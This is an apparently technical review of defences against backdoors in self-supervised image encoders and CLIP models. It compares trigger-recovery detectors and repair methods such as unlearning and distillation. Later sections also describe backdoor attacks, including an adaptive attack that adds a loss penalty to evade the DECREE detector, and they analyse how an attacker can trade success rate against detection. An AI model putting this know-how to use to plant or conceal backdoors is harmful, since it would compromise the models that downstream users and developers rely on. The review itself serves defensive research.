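On classifiers, Wang and colleagues' method for recovering triggers worked for eight kinds of trigger, including photo filters and warping, and the recovered triggers succeeded on 95.6% of images on average. For encoders, they tested only the BadEncoder attack, with a white square as the trigger. The encoder was trained on CIFAR-10, and they measured attack success with downstream classifiers for STL-10.

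| Attack target | Success of the true trigger | Success of the recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 98.92% | 99.92% |
| Truck | 99.81% | 99.75% |
| Horse | 94.88% | 91.35% |
| Average | 97.87% | 97.01% |

The recovered triggers worked almost as well as the real ones and show a similar patch in the same corner. For "airplane", the recovered trigger did slightly better than the original. This is possible because the search optimises the pattern for success, while the attacker chose the white square in advance.

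This is good evidence that a defender who has the right reference image can recover a working trigger, but much weaker evidence that the method can detect a backdoor. The three classes in the table are the attacker's own targets, and Wang and colleagues do not report a search towards any other class or on a clean encoder. An optimised pattern might also move many images into the "truck" class of a classifier built on a clean encoder, and without that control we can't tell how unusual a 97% success rate is.

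Wang and colleagues report such a test for classifiers, which counts a classifier as backdoored if the recovered trigger for any label succeeds more than 90% of the time. With patch triggers, this rule flagged 19 of 20 backdoored classifiers and 1 of 20 clean ones. All three encoder results would exceed the same threshold, but "horse" by little more than one percentage point. The rule also requires a downstream classifier to measure success, which removes part of the advantage of working on the encoder directly.

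Relying on a reference image is also a strong assumption, because the defender does not know which photograph the attacker used. Another photograph of a truck may have a similar embedding, but Jia and colleagues' attack failed with a different truck photograph, which shows that one image does not always represent its class well. Wang and colleagues followed BadEncoder's own procedure for reference images, so their test may have been easier than a defender's real task. If the target is a house number and the defender tries only images of animals and vehicles, every search will be directed at the wrong part of the embedding space.

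Running time also rises with the number of candidates. On classifiers, UNICORN took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse, which was already far slower than DECREE. This may be acceptable for ten classes but would be much less practical for a thousand. The only encoder test used a white square, so it is unknown whether the extra networks help recover filters, warps or CTRL's frequency changes from an encoder.

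In CLIP, captions can replace the reference images. *InverTune* (2025) uses captions for all the classes under consideration to search for a trigger that aligns images with the caption of a target class. It also limits the trigger's size and visible effect on the image, and adds a term that stops stamped images from moving too far towards the target caption. Captions are much easier to collect than reference images because a defender can write one for any class. But the defender still has to think of the right class, and an encoder trained only on images has no text encoder to embed a caption.

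## Can recovered triggers expose subtler backdoors and repair the encoder?

DECREE works well on strong attacks with patch triggers, but it missed two of the three poisoning attacks that Feng and colleagues tested. Encoders poisoned with SSL-Backdoor and CTRL both scored about 0.23, well above the threshold of 0.1, so DECREE classified them as clean. It detected CorruptEncoder, a poisoning attack with a patch trigger, with a score of about 0.08.

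The two misses have different explanations. The SSL-Backdoor attack succeeded on less than 10% of triggered images, and Feng and colleagues designed DECREE for attacks that succeed on more than 99%. DECREE searches for a pattern that gives stamped images an average pairwise similarity of 0.99, and a weak backdoor makes that only slightly easier. Suppose a trigger moves one image in ten into a tight cluster and leaves the others where they were. Only 1% of pairs then have both images in the cluster, so the average similarity rises from 0.24 to about 0.25. To reach 0.99, the pattern must also move the other nine images, and on those the encoder behaves like a clean one.

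CTRL's trigger is a faint change across the whole image, while DECREE searches for a small mask. This difference can't fully explain why CTRL is harder to detect, because DECREE detected blended and warped triggers in CLIP encoders that also responded to a small pattern. CTRL may also be harder to detect because the attacker puts the trigger only on images of the target class, so the encoder never learns directly that the trigger should override the content of other images.

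Zheng and colleagues report that DECREE's accuracy on these two attacks is about 50%, no better than guessing. Their method, SSL-Cleanse, compares patterns across possible targets as Neural Cleanse does, but its targets are clusters of embeddings instead of classes.

### Choosing the number of clusters

The defender embeds the clean set with the suspect encoder and sorts the embeddings into $K$ clusters with K-means, a standard algorithm that groups points around $K$ centres. K-means needs to know $K$ in advance, so SSL-Cleanse tries a list of values and measures how well each one fits. For image $i$, the silhouette score is

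$$q_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i,\,b_i)}$$

where $a_i$ is the average distance to the other images in its cluster and $b_i$ is the average distance to the images in the nearest other cluster. If these distances are 2 and 5, the score is $3/5 = 0.6$. A score near 1 means that the image fits its own cluster much better than any other, and a negative score means that it is closer to another cluster.

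The defender averages the scores for each $K$ and looks for a bend in the curve, after which extra clusters help less. An existing method, Kneedle, rescales the curve to run from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and picks the point furthest from the straight line between its ends. On ImageNet-100 it picked 20 clusters, although the data has 100 classes. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to noisy images. They smooth the curve by averaging each score with its neighbours, so that one unusually high value has less influence. For example, scores of 0.20, 0.35 and 0.23 at three neighbouring values of $K$ give a smoothed score of 0.26 for the middle value. With smoothing, Kneedle picked 100 clusters.

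### Two searches for each cluster

For each cluster, SSL-Cleanse searches for a pattern that makes images from other clusters embed like images from this one. At each step it takes a random image $x_i$ from the cluster and a random image $x_j$ from elsewhere, and stamps $x_j$ with a mask $m$ and pattern $t$ to make $x'_j$. It runs two separate searches, which minimise

$$L_{\text{area}} = -\cos\left(f'(x_i),\,f'(x'_j)\right) + \lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

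$$L_{\text{magnitude}} = -\cos\left(f'(x_i),\,f'(x'_j)\right) + \lambda\,\|m \odot t\|_1$$

Here $f'$ is the suspect encoder and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search favours small patterns. The value of $\lambda$ starts at 0.01 and changes during the search. The area search suits patches such as SSL-Backdoor's, while the magnitude search is meant for faint whole-image triggers such as CTRL's.

Both searches have a definite target, as in UNICORN, but the targets come from the clean set, so the defender doesn't need reference images or knowledge of what the clusters represent.

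The magnitude penalty may have a loophole. Taken literally, it is zero for a pattern made entirely of zeros, however much of the image the pattern covers, so the search could blank out the whole image without being penalized. A blank image can resemble at most a few clusters, and those clusters might then look suspicious in a clean encoder.

### The outlier test

SSL-Cleanse now has a list of areas and a list of magnitudes, with one value per cluster in each. For a value $v_i$ in a list with median $\tilde v$, the anomaly index is

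$$M_i = \frac{|v_i - \tilde v|}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{median}_k\,|v_k - \tilde v|}$$

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the values follow a bell curve. If a pattern is smaller than the median and has an index above 2, the method flags the encoder and identifies the pattern's cluster as the likely target.

Suppose an encoder has seven clusters, whose recovered patterns have areas of 12, 50, 54, 56, 60, 62 and 66. The median is 56. The distances from it are 44, 6, 2, 0, 4, 6 and 10, and their median is 6, so the denominator is $1.4826 \times 6 = 8.9$. The smallest pattern has an index of $44/8.9 = 4.9$ and raises an alarm. The largest has an index of 1.1.

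If the smallest area were 38 instead of 12, neither median would change and the index would be 2.02, which would still raise an alarm. A pattern about a third smaller than the typical one can therefore count as an outlier if the other patterns are similar in size. Clean encoders will sometimes have such a pattern by chance, and this is more likely with more clusters. If the areas followed a bell curve, a clean encoder with 100 clusters would have about a 90% chance of at least one false outlier. The measured false-alarm rate was much lower, so the real areas must include fewer low values than a bell curve would.

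### Results on 1,200 encoders

Zheng and colleagues tested SSL-Cleanse on 600 clean and 600 poisoned 18-layer ResNets. The table shows how many of the 50 encoders in each group the method flagged.

| Training data | Training method | SSL-Backdoor: detected | SSL-Backdoor: false alarms | CTRL: detected | CTRL: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BYOL | 35 | 5 | 36 | 4 |
| | SimCLR | 33 | 4 | 39 | 5 |
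| | MoCo v2 | 31 | 5 | 37 | 5 |
| ImageNet-100 | BYOL | 38 | 8 | 43 | 8 |
| | SimCLR | 34 | 7 | 46 | 8 |
| | MoCo v2 | 36 | 7 | 42 | 8 |

The method classified 82.2% of the ImageNet-100 encoders and 80.5% of the CIFAR-10 encoders correctly. Overall, it missed a quarter of the poisoned encoders and flagged 12% of the clean ones. The false-alarm rate was 15% on ImageNet-100 and 9% on CIFAR-10, which would fit if more clusters produce more chance outliers. DECREE had far fewer false alarms in its main test.

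SSL-Cleanse detected 81% of the CTRL encoders but only 69% of the SSL-Backdoor encoders. Attack strength may explain part of this difference, since CTRL succeeded more often in almost every setting. Attack strength also makes SSL-Cleanse harder to compare with DECREE, because Zheng and colleagues' SSL-Backdoor attacks had success rates of 32% to 48%, while the attack that DECREE missed had a rate below 10%. Nobody has shown that SSL-Cleanse would detect a backdoor that weak.

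The method also needs more data than DECREE. With 10% of ImageNet-100, roughly 12,700 images, it detected 43 of 50 CTRL encoders trained with BYOL, and with 5% it detected 38. On CIFAR-10, the number fell from 38 of 50 with 5,000 images to 28 with 2,500. A scan with 10% of ImageNet-100 took about 20 minutes on two graphics cards, which is slower than DECREE but much faster than training an encoder.

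Detection accuracy depends heavily on the number of clusters. On ImageNet-100, it fell from 80% to about 50% when Zheng and colleagues used the unsmoothed estimate of 20 clusters. A typical cluster then contains about five of the 100 classes, so only about one target image in five comes from the attacker's class, and the search mostly moves towards other classes that the trigger doesn't imitate.

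The same problem would arise if the clean set contained no images of the target class, because the search would have no cluster to aim at. Zheng and colleagues allow the defender to use images from another source, but their data test used portions of the training sets, which contain every possible target. They did not test BadEncoder, whose target can come from outside the encoder's training data.

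### Training the encoder to ignore a pattern

A recovered trigger lets the defender activate a backdoor that clean images would leave dormant. SSL-Cleanse uses it to repair the encoder as follows:

1. Keep one copy of the suspect encoder fixed as $f'$, and train another copy, $h$.
2. Take a clean image and alter it in two ways, as in contrastive learning, to make $x_1$ and $x_2$.
3. Half the time, stamp $x_2$ with a recovered trigger that belongs to a different cluster. Call the result $\hat x_2$, whether or not it has a trigger.
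4. Train $h$ to minimise

$$L = -\,\mathrm{similarity}\left(f'(x_1),\,h(\hat x_2)\right)$$

This is a form of distillation in which the teacher receives only the clean image. If $\hat x_2$ is an image of a cat with the trigger, the student is trained to give it the embedding that the teacher gives to the same image without the trigger. The unstamped images preserve the encoder's normal behaviour. An image from the target cluster already belongs where the trigger would move it, so stamping it would teach the student little.

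Averaged over the three training methods, the results were:

| Training data | Attack | Attack success, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SSL-Backdoor | 42.8% → 0.9% | 83.1% → 81.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | CTRL | 73.3% → 1.6% | 81.8% → 80.7% |
| ImageNet-100 | SSL-Backdoor | 33.4% → 0.3% | 60.8% → 59.6% |
| ImageNet-100 | CTRL | 41.9% → 0.3% | 52.3% → 50.9% |

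The often quoted 0.3% is the average for ImageNet-100, and the average for CIFAR-10 was 1.2%. Repair lowered accuracy by a little over one point on both datasets and took about seven minutes on ImageNet-100.

These attack success rates are lower than the 10% expected on CIFAR-10 because Zheng and colleagues count only misclassified images, which excludes images that belong to the target class. Ordinary mistakes by the repaired classifiers would put about 0.45% of images from other classes in any one ImageNet-100 class, and about 2% in any one CIFAR-10 class. By this comparison, the trigger had almost no effect left.

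However, the figures probably cover only encoders in which the detector found a backdoor. SSL-Cleanse has nothing to unlearn if it flags no trigger, and it missed 12 of the 50 ImageNet-100 encoders poisoned with SSL-Backdoor and trained with BYOL. If those 12 had kept an attack success rate of 33%, the average over all 50 would have been about 8%, not the reported 0.14%. A defender who runs the full method on an unknown encoder should expect a rate closer to 8%.

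A backdoor can also remain despite a low attack success rate if the trigger now sends images to a different wrong class. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026) describe this problem in text classifiers in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*. Gradient ascent, a common unlearning method, trains a classifier to make the attacker's class less likely when the trigger is present. The lost probability must go to other classes, and one of them can become the new target. The paper's alternative method trains the classifier to give the same output and have similar internal activations with and without the trigger.

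SSL-Cleanse follows the same principle by pulling a stamped image's embedding back towards that of the clean image, so it is less likely to create a new target than gradient ascent is. Accuracy on triggered images would test this directly, but Zheng and colleagues report accuracy only on clean images.

### Unlearning with DECREE's trigger

Han and colleagues got a very different result when they used DECREE's triggers for repair, as a comparison for MIMIC. They tried to remove the recovered trigger's influence, presumably by increasing the similarity between clean images and stamped copies. Their paper describes "reducing" the similarity, but that would make the problem worse. The table gives attack success before and after repair with 2,000 clean images.

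| Encoder trained on | Downstream task | BadEncoder | SSL-Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 99.1% → 86.1% | 67.7% → 12.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 99.0% → 82.3% | 80.0% → 27.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 99.7% → 89.0% | 36.8% → 11.5% |
| STL-10 | GTSRB | 91.2% → 98.4% | 39.1% → 9.3% |
| STL-10 | SVHN | 99.9% → 21.5% | 60.3% → 16.3% |
| STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | 97.0% → 91.4% | 20.1% → 11.4% |
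| Average | | 97.7% → 78.1% | 50.7% → 14.7% |

Against BadEncoder, the repair left an average attack success rate of 78.10%, which rises to 89% without the unusually low result for the STL-10 encoder on SVHN. Clean accuracy fell from 76.30% to 68.71%, so the repair changed the encoder substantially without removing the backdoor.

Contrary to what DECREE's detection results would suggest, repair with its recovered triggers worked fairly well against SSL-Backdoor but failed to remove BadEncoder. DECREE detects BadEncoder almost perfectly but missed SSL-Backdoor in Feng and colleagues' test. The recovered trigger may have contributed little to the success against SSL-Backdoor, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same images reduced that attack's success rate to 16.9%. Fine-tuning also reduced BadEncoder's success rate to 17.5%, while unlearning left it at 78.1%. Since unlearning did worse than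 fine-tuning without any trigger, the choice of trigger can't fully explain the failure, and something in the training procedure probably protected the backdoor too.

Han and colleagues blame the quality of the triggers. DECREE only requires stamped images to resemble each other, which guides the search less than a known pair of classes would. It also recovers one trigger from a fixed encoder, so it doesn't check whether another trigger still works after the repair begins.

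MOTH, another baseline, generates triggers repeatedly. This may have helped against BadEncoder, where MOTH left a much lower attack success rate than DECREE's trigger did. But MOTH still did worse than fine-tuning on both attack success and accuracy.

### Why detection needs less than repair

A detector can work with part of the trigger, but a repair has to remove the response to all of it. Call the recovered pattern $p$ and the true trigger $e$. Unlearning trains the encoder so that

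$$h(x \oplus p) \approx f'(x)$$

but the defender needs $h(x \oplus e)$ to be close to $f'(x)$ too. The first condition leads to the second only if the encoder processes the two patterns in much the same way.

Searching for the smallest possible pattern makes a mismatch more likely. If the backdoor responds to any corner of a white square, the smallest pattern might contain only one corner, and an encoder that learns to ignore that corner could still respond to the other three. This may have happened with DECREE, whose pattern for the standard square was much smaller than the real trigger.

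Tests in *InverTune* show that a strong size penalty can spoil a recovered trigger. The researchers recovered triggers from CLIP models with six different backdoors, then made the penalty on the mask ten times stronger.

| Backdoor | Success of the recovered trigger, normal penalty | Penalty ten times stronger |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, a patch | 83.7% | 43.3% |
| Blended noise | 90.2% | 10.0% |
| SIG, faint stripes | 76.4% | 0.1% |
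| WaNet, slight warping | 90.8% | 20.0% |
| BadEncoder | 75.6% | 62.5% |
| BadCLIP | 89.7% | 20.8% |

BadCLIP, an attack designed for CLIP, optimises its own trigger. The stronger size penalty made every recovered trigger less effective, especially those for faint or whole-image backdoors. BadEncoder's trigger lost the least effectiveness, so the size penalty may not be the main reason Han and colleagues' repair failed.

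A recovered pattern can also lead the defender to the wrong target. In tests on labelled classifiers, *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) found that unlearning a class that only looked like the attacker's target left the attack intact. The method therefore unlearns each candidate class in turn and keeps the repair that makes the attack's success rate collapse. For whole-image triggers, it fine-tunes on clean images instead of recovering a compact pattern. This worked for most of the classifiers tested but may not be enough for larger models. In *InverTune*, fine-tuning left attack success rates of 64% for blended noise and 58% for warping.

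### Do the repair results conflict?

The success of SSL-Cleanse is compatible with the failure of DECREE's triggers because the two tests differed in most respects. SSL-Cleanse repaired encoders backdoored through poisoned training data, while DECREE's triggers failed on BadEncoder, which tampers with the encoder directly. SSL-Cleanse also searched for triggers that move images towards a particular cluster, and it trained the encoder against a fixed copy, probably with several times as many images as the DECREE test.

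Both groups tested SSL-Backdoor, and their results are closer than they look. Han and colleagues' success rates include images that actually belong to the attacker's class, so their rates of 11.5% on STL-10 and 11.4% on CIFAR-10 are close to the 10% expected without a backdoor. Their rates on GTSRB, 12.9% and 9.3%, are above the usual baseline of about 3%, so some of the backdoor may have survived.

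SSL-Cleanse still needs to be tested on BadEncoder. Zhang and colleagues list it among the defences they compare with SSLDefender, but report no results for it in their tables. If the clean set contained the target class, searching towards the right cluster might well recover a useful trigger, as UNICORN did with the right reference image.

Zhang and colleagues tested DECREE's trigger with their own repair procedure. On an STL-10 encoder, this reduced BadEncoder's success rate from 96.75% to 35.23%. With SSLDefender's own trigger, the rate for the same kind of encoder fell to 1.95%, which supports Han and colleagues' view that the quality of the trigger matters. But 35% is less than half of the 78% that remained in Han and colleagues' test, which suggests that the procedure matters too.

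In another test, Zhang and colleagues replaced the recovered trigger with three arbitrary patterns of similar structure. These left attack success rates of 41%, 51% and 77% on a CIFAR-10 encoder, compared with 1.89% for the recovered trigger. DECREE's trigger did only slightly better than the best arbitrary pattern, although it was tested on a different encoder.

### Joining trigger recovery to distillation

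SSLDefender improves on DECREE's search by looking for a range of triggers instead of one minimal pattern. It trains several small networks, or generators, to turn random noise into triggers. With the signs arranged so that higher similarity is better, the loss for $n$ generators is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(\max(0,\;\epsilon_k - \bar s_k) - \eta\, I_k\right)$$

Here $\bar s_k$ is the average similarity of images stamped with generator $k$'s trigger, and $\epsilon_k$ is the similarity it should reach. These thresholds range from 0 to 1, so some generators learn weak triggers and others learn strong ones. $I_k$ estimates the mutual information between random noise and the trigger, and $\eta$ is its weight. Rewarding mutual information should stop a generator from producing the same pattern every time. The loss does not penalize trigger size, so this search is better suited to repair than to detection.

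The repair then trains the encoder to treat images alike with and without the recovered trigger, while matching a fine-tuned teacher on clean images. On a CIFAR-10 encoder, the first part alone removed the backdoor, reducing BadEncoder's success rate to 0.94%, but it also lowered accuracy from 80.98% to 73.54%. Adding distillation from the teacher kept accuracy at 81.16%.

SSLDefender also worked on some triggers that a patch search should find difficult. The attack success rate of a frequency-based trigger fell from 89.79% to 0.62% on CIFAR-10, and that of a random-noise trigger from 92.17% to 1.04%. Zhang and colleagues explain that they look for a pattern that activates the same behaviour as the attacker's trigger, not an exact copy of it.

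The results need some caution because the clean images came from the test set, which could inflate accuracy if the same images were also used in the evaluation. Some of the reported standard deviations are also impossible. In one case, the attack success rate averages 0.34% over five runs with a standard deviation of 1.88 points, but since rates can't be negative, the standard deviation could be at most about 0.8 points. The large reductions are probably real, but the tables don't reliably show how much they vary.

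Yang and colleagues (2024), in *SSL-ABD*, also join a simulated trigger to distillation. They treat repair as a contest between two optimisations. A typical problem of this kind has the form

$$\min_h\;\max_p\;\mathrm{avg}_x\,D\left(h(x \oplus p),\,f'(x)\right)$$

where $D$ measures the distance between embeddings. The inner search finds a pattern $p$ that disturbs the embeddings as much as possible, and the outer training teaches $h$ to resist it. Yang and colleagues report that their method removed SSL-Backdoor and CTRL. Zheng and colleagues object that a defender who doesn't know the target class will have trouble simulating the trigger. The search may find an ordinary weakness of the encoder and strengthen it there, without touching the backdoor.

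### Repairing image-text encoders

*Adversarial Backdoor Defense in CLIP* (2024) trains the model, without recovering a trigger, on images with adversarial perturbations meant to activate some of the same features as the backdoor. It lowered the attack success rate more than CleanCLIP, a defence that fine-tunes on clean image-caption pairs, by 9 points for a patch, 11 for blended noise and 54 for BadCLIP.

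*InverTune* uses an adversarial perturbation only to identify the attack's target. It optimises the perturbation to make CLIP misclassify images in general, then checks which class gains the most predictions. In a model whose attack target was "mushroom", that class gained 97 percentage points, while the next highest, "agaric" (a kind of mushroom), gained about 2. The method then recovers a trigger for the caption of the class it identified.

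The repair changes only the neurons that respond most differently to clean and stamped images. It trains those neurons to respond alike to both, and adds a term that preserves the original similarities between clean images and captions. This last step uses 64 clean images, although the whole method uses 50,000.

Across six backdoors in a 50-layer CLIP model, average attack success on ImageNet fell from 90.2% to 0.3%, and average accuracy fell from 57.6% to 55.0%. BadCLIP's success rate, which was still 86% after ordinary fine-tuning, fell to 0.5%. Accuracy fell more in two vision transformers, by six to seven points.

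Recovering the trigger made the repair much more effective. The adversarial perturbation was good enough to identify the target, but when the researchers used it for the repair, the attack still succeeded 53.2% of the time on average. With the recovered trigger, the average success rate was 0.13%, at similar accuracy.

SSLDefender can also repair CLIP's image encoder without captions. For encoders attacked with BadEncoder, Zhang and colleagues reduced attack success rates from more than 99% to between 0.6% and 2.0% on three downstream tasks. Accuracy fell by seven points on STL-10, four on SVHN and eight on GTSRB. These drops were much larger than those for their CIFAR-10 encoders on two of the three tasks.

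*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* takes a less obvious route, in which the defender first makes the backdoor stronger. The defender fine-tunes the suspect model on triggered images paired with the attack target and records how the weights change. If $\theta_b$ are the original weights and $\theta_{b+t}$ the weights after this training, the repaired weights are

$$\theta_b - \alpha\,(\theta_{b+t} - \theta_b)$$

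where $\alpha$ controls the size of the correction. The idea is that the extra training mostly moves the weights in a direction that serves the backdoor, so moving them the opposite way should weaken it. If one weight rises from 0.50 to 0.53 and $\alpha$ is 2, the repaired weight is 0.44.

With 2,000 images carrying the true trigger, this correction reduced attack success from 91–100% to at most 2% in nine tests on CLIP classifiers, while accuracy fell by one to four points. The correction from one model also worked on others with the same trigger, even when the trigger led to a different class, so it seems to capture the model's response to the trigger more than the target class.

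The researchers also used recovered triggers on models whose attack they treated as unknown. They report removing the backdoors while preserving more than 90% of clean accuracy. The defender still has to identify the target before fine-tuning towards it, and identifying it in the "television" case required a clean model for comparison.

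## Which backdoors survive these defences?

DECREE depends on triggered images having almost identical embeddings, and on a small pattern being enough to produce this effect. Distillation depends on a student being able to learn the encoder's useful features without also learning the backdoor. A backdoor that breaks one of these assumptions may survive even if it is weaker than the ones the defence removes. According to Huang and colleagues, attackers have also moved from conspicuous patches to optimised triggers, which make triggered images harder to tell from clean ones.

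### When triggered images spread out

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows exactly how a defence works and tries to evade it. Feng and colleagues ran one against DECREE by adding a penalty to BadEncoder's loss:

$$L_{\text{adapt}} = L_{\text{atk}} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\cos\left(f'(x_p \oplus e),\,f'(x_q \oplus e)\right)$$

Here $L_{\text{atk}}$ is the original loss, $e$ is the trigger, and $\alpha$ is the weight the attacker gives to evasion. The penalty is the average similarity between triggered images, which DECREE's search is designed to raise above 0.99.

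For each value of $\alpha$, Feng and colleagues made ten backdoored ResNet-18 encoders from CIFAR-10, with an STL-10 truck as the attack target. The table gives the averages. A score below 0.1 counts as a detection.

| Evasion weight $\alpha$ | DECREE score | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.056 | 99.73% | 76.22% |
| 0.5 | 0.084 | 93.60% | 72.95% |
| 1 | 0.140 | 69.90% | 72.48% |
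| 2 | 0.276 | 31.00% | 72.08% |

On average, DECREE detects the backdoor at $\alpha = 0.5$ but misses it at $\alpha = 1$, where the trigger fails on about three images in ten. At $\alpha = 2$ the score is far above the threshold, but the attack works less than a third of the time. Feng and colleagues conclude that it is difficult for an attacker to evade DECREE while keeping a high success rate.

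The attacker's two aims conflict because, as before, an average similarity of $c$ to the attack target guarantees an average similarity of at least $c^2$ among the triggered images. If the attacker wants triggered images to be no more alike than random clean images, which had an average similarity of 0.24, then $c$ can be at most $\sqrt{0.24}$, or about 0.49. This is far below the near-perfect match that BadEncoder normally optimizes for.

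This makes evasion harder but doesn't rule it out. A downstream classifier assigns a whole region of the embedding space to each class, so a triggered image only has to land in the target class's region. The table also implies that an attacker can evade detection with a higher success rate than the conclusion suggests. Linear interpolation between the middle two rows gives an attack success rate of about 87% at a score of 0.1. Individual encoders vary around these averages, so some of those with $\alpha = 0.5$ may have passed as clean. Even the 70% success rate at $\alpha = 1$ would indicate a serious backdoor, since the rate without one is about 10% on this task.

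Raising the threshold to 0.15 would catch the average encoder at $\alpha = 1$ but would also cause more false alarms, because clean encoders can score only just above 0.1. The attack lowers clean accuracy by about four points, but this is little help to a defender who has only the suspect encoder and so doesn't know how accurate the original was.

### When the search finds no small pattern

DECREE can also miss a backdoor whose triggered images cluster, either because no single small pattern moves images into the cluster or because the search fails to find such a pattern. Feng and colleagues designed it for triggers that stay the same on every image. This seemed a modest restriction because the varying triggers they tried on encoders had failed. *DSBA* (2026) has since presented an encoder attack with dynamic triggers and reports a DECREE score of 0.24 in one test. *IPBA* (2025) attacks encoders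 that several parties train together without pooling their images, and reports scores above 0.1 for all its triggers.

An attack escapes the trade-off between stealth and success only if it has both a high score and a high success rate on the same encoder. SSL-Backdoor also evaded DECREE, but only as a weak attack.

*Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) reports attacks on two large encoders with success rates of 98% to 100% and DECREE scores of 0.220 and 0.498, close to those of clean encoders. Liu and Zhang counted an attack as successful when a vision-language model built on the encoder mentioned the main subject of the target image in its caption. This measure is at least as demanding as the classification measure in Feng and colleagues' test, because the model had no fixed list of classes to choose from.

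Spreading out the triggered images can't fully explain this result. In one of the two encoders, a version of CLIP, triggered images had an average similarity of about 0.85 to the attack target. By the inequality above, their average similarity to each other was at least 0.72, so they still formed a fairly tight cluster. DECREE may have missed the backdoor because the similarity produced by the real trigger fell short of the required 0.99, or because the search never found a similar pattern.

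Conversely, in the same experiments DECREE flagged a CLIP encoder attacked with BadEncoder, although that attack succeeded only about 2% of the time. The attack had badly damaged the encoder's normal behaviour, which may partly explain its low DECREE score. A low score is evidence that something is wrong with an encoder, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the backdoor is.

The hidden backdoor of Jin and colleagues, which fine-tuning reactivates, is a second case. DECREE flagged none of their five models before or after fine-tuning, although the trigger worked 87% of the time afterwards. The pattern DECREE recovered did not resemble the real trigger. Neural Cleanse flagged one of the fine-tuned models, but the attacker's target was not among the five classes it ranked as most suspicious. These models were ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, not self-supervised encoders, so this is weaker evidence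 about DECREE's intended use than Liu and Zhang's result.

To use the hidden backdoor, the attacker must anticipate the victim's task and collect similar images in advance. On house-number digits, the trigger changed 45% of predictions for images from other classes to the attacker's class. When Jin and colleagues tested the same model on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the figure fell to 1%.

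CLIP-Inspector, a different form of trigger inversion, did find this backdoor, which evades DECREE. It is designed for CLIP models that a user has adapted to a particular task, and it searches for triggers using images from outside that task. It flagged all five of Jin and colleagues' CLIP models. Repair with the recovered triggers then reduced attack success to 2.15%, with clean accuracy at 95.07%. CLIP-Inspector may have an advantage over DECREE because it can use an adapted CLIP model's list of classes, while DECREE has to work without one. CLIP-Inspector cannot be used on an encoder trained only on images.

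### When the backdoor shares features with useful behaviour

Distillation does not look for triggered images, so hiding them among clean ones should not help a backdoor survive it. Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?*, tested this in an expanded version of the earlier comparison of teachers, students and losses. They added three newer attacks:

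| Attack | Distinguishing feature | Attack success before distillation | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | A faint change in the image's frequencies | 44.05% | 9.68% |
| DRUPE | Triggered embeddings distributed like clean ones | 76.68% | 11.37% |
| BLTO | A trigger optimised together with the embedding space | 52.45% | 40.95% |

Distillation greatly reduced the success rates of CTRL and DRUPE. Both final rates are close to the 10% expected on a ten-class task without a backdoor, but Han and colleagues do not name the downstream task. If it were GTSRB, where the baseline is about 3%, the same rates would mean that the backdoor had partly survived.

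Ordinary photographs might have contained something like CTRL's faint trigger, so it is reassuring that the student apparently learned little of the backdoor from them. DRUPE's result shows that a backdoor built to avoid detection can still be easy to remove.

BLTO kept most of its effect after distillation. If the baseline was 10%, its success rate fell from about 42 points above the baseline to 31, so nearly three-quarters of the effect remained. Han and colleagues attribute this to entanglement, meaning that the backdoor relies on some of the same features the encoder uses to recognise ordinary images.

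Distillation normally works because the backdoor adds almost nothing to the embeddings of clean images. A backdoor may survive if its trigger strongly activates features that the encoder also uses to recognise ordinary objects, such as trucks. Those features are active on clean photographs of trucks, so the student has to learn them to be accurate. The trigger may then activate them in the student too, even if the student copies no separate backdoor component from the teacher. Adding more clean images may only teach the student the shared features better.

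If this explanation is right, the trigger might also have some effect on a clean encoder, which needs features for recognising trucks too. Part of BLTO's 40.95% could then come from an ordinary weakness rather than an inherited backdoor. Testing the trigger on a clean encoder would distinguish these causes, but Han and colleagues do not report this control. They also do not say whether the student they used against the three attacks started from the suspect encoder's weights or was a new network. Starting from those weights tends to preserve more of a backdoor, so a new network might have done better against BLTO.

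How the encoder was originally trained seems to matter less than the design of the attack. Distillation reduced BadEncoder's attack success rate from near 100% to 24.4% for encoders trained with SimCLR, 26.8% with MoCo v2 and 23.0% with BYOL.

Jin and colleagues' tests of fine-pruning suggest that their backdoor is also hard to separate from useful behaviour. They took models in which fine-tuning had already activated the backdoor, removed the neurons least active on clean images, then trained the models further on clean images to restore their accuracy.

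| Stage | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 92.87% | 87.05% |
| After pruning | 61.69% | 20.13% |
| After further clean training | 92.38% | 47.63% |

Pruning weakened the backdoor but also reduced the model's accuracy by about a third, and clean training then restored both the accuracy and the backdoor. The two may depend on some of the same neurons, or pruning may have damaged the model so badly that it could no longer do anything reliably, including respond to the trigger. MARTINI, a newer method that recovers triggers and trains the model to resist them, left an attack success rate of 81.5% after clean fine-tuning.

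### MIMIC's adaptive test

MIMIC also relies on a form of separability, since it uses mutual information to decide which layers to copy most closely. Han and colleagues tested it against an attacker who adds a loss term that makes this measure similar for clean and triggered images. The attack succeeded on only 33.29% of triggered images before any defence and on 11.88% after MIMIC.

They attribute the low starting rate to another conflict of aims, in which the added term pushes clean and triggered features to be the same while the attack needs triggered images to behave differently. This is plausible, but the test is less informative than DECREE's. Feng and colleagues varied the weight on evasion and showed what the attacker gave up at each step. MIMIC's test covers only one adaptive attack, which was already weak, so it does not show whether a smaller weight on evasion would have produced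 a stronger backdoor that still survived.

The attack may also have targeted the wrong part of the method. MIMIC calculates its layer weights from clean images alone, so making triggered images look similar by the same measure may not affect those weights much. A backdoor that remains partly active on clean images would be a more informative test, because all distillation depends on the backdoor being inactive on them. BLTO would suit this test, but Han and colleagues used only BadEncoder, SSL-Backdoor and this adaptive attack in their tests on self-supervised encoders.

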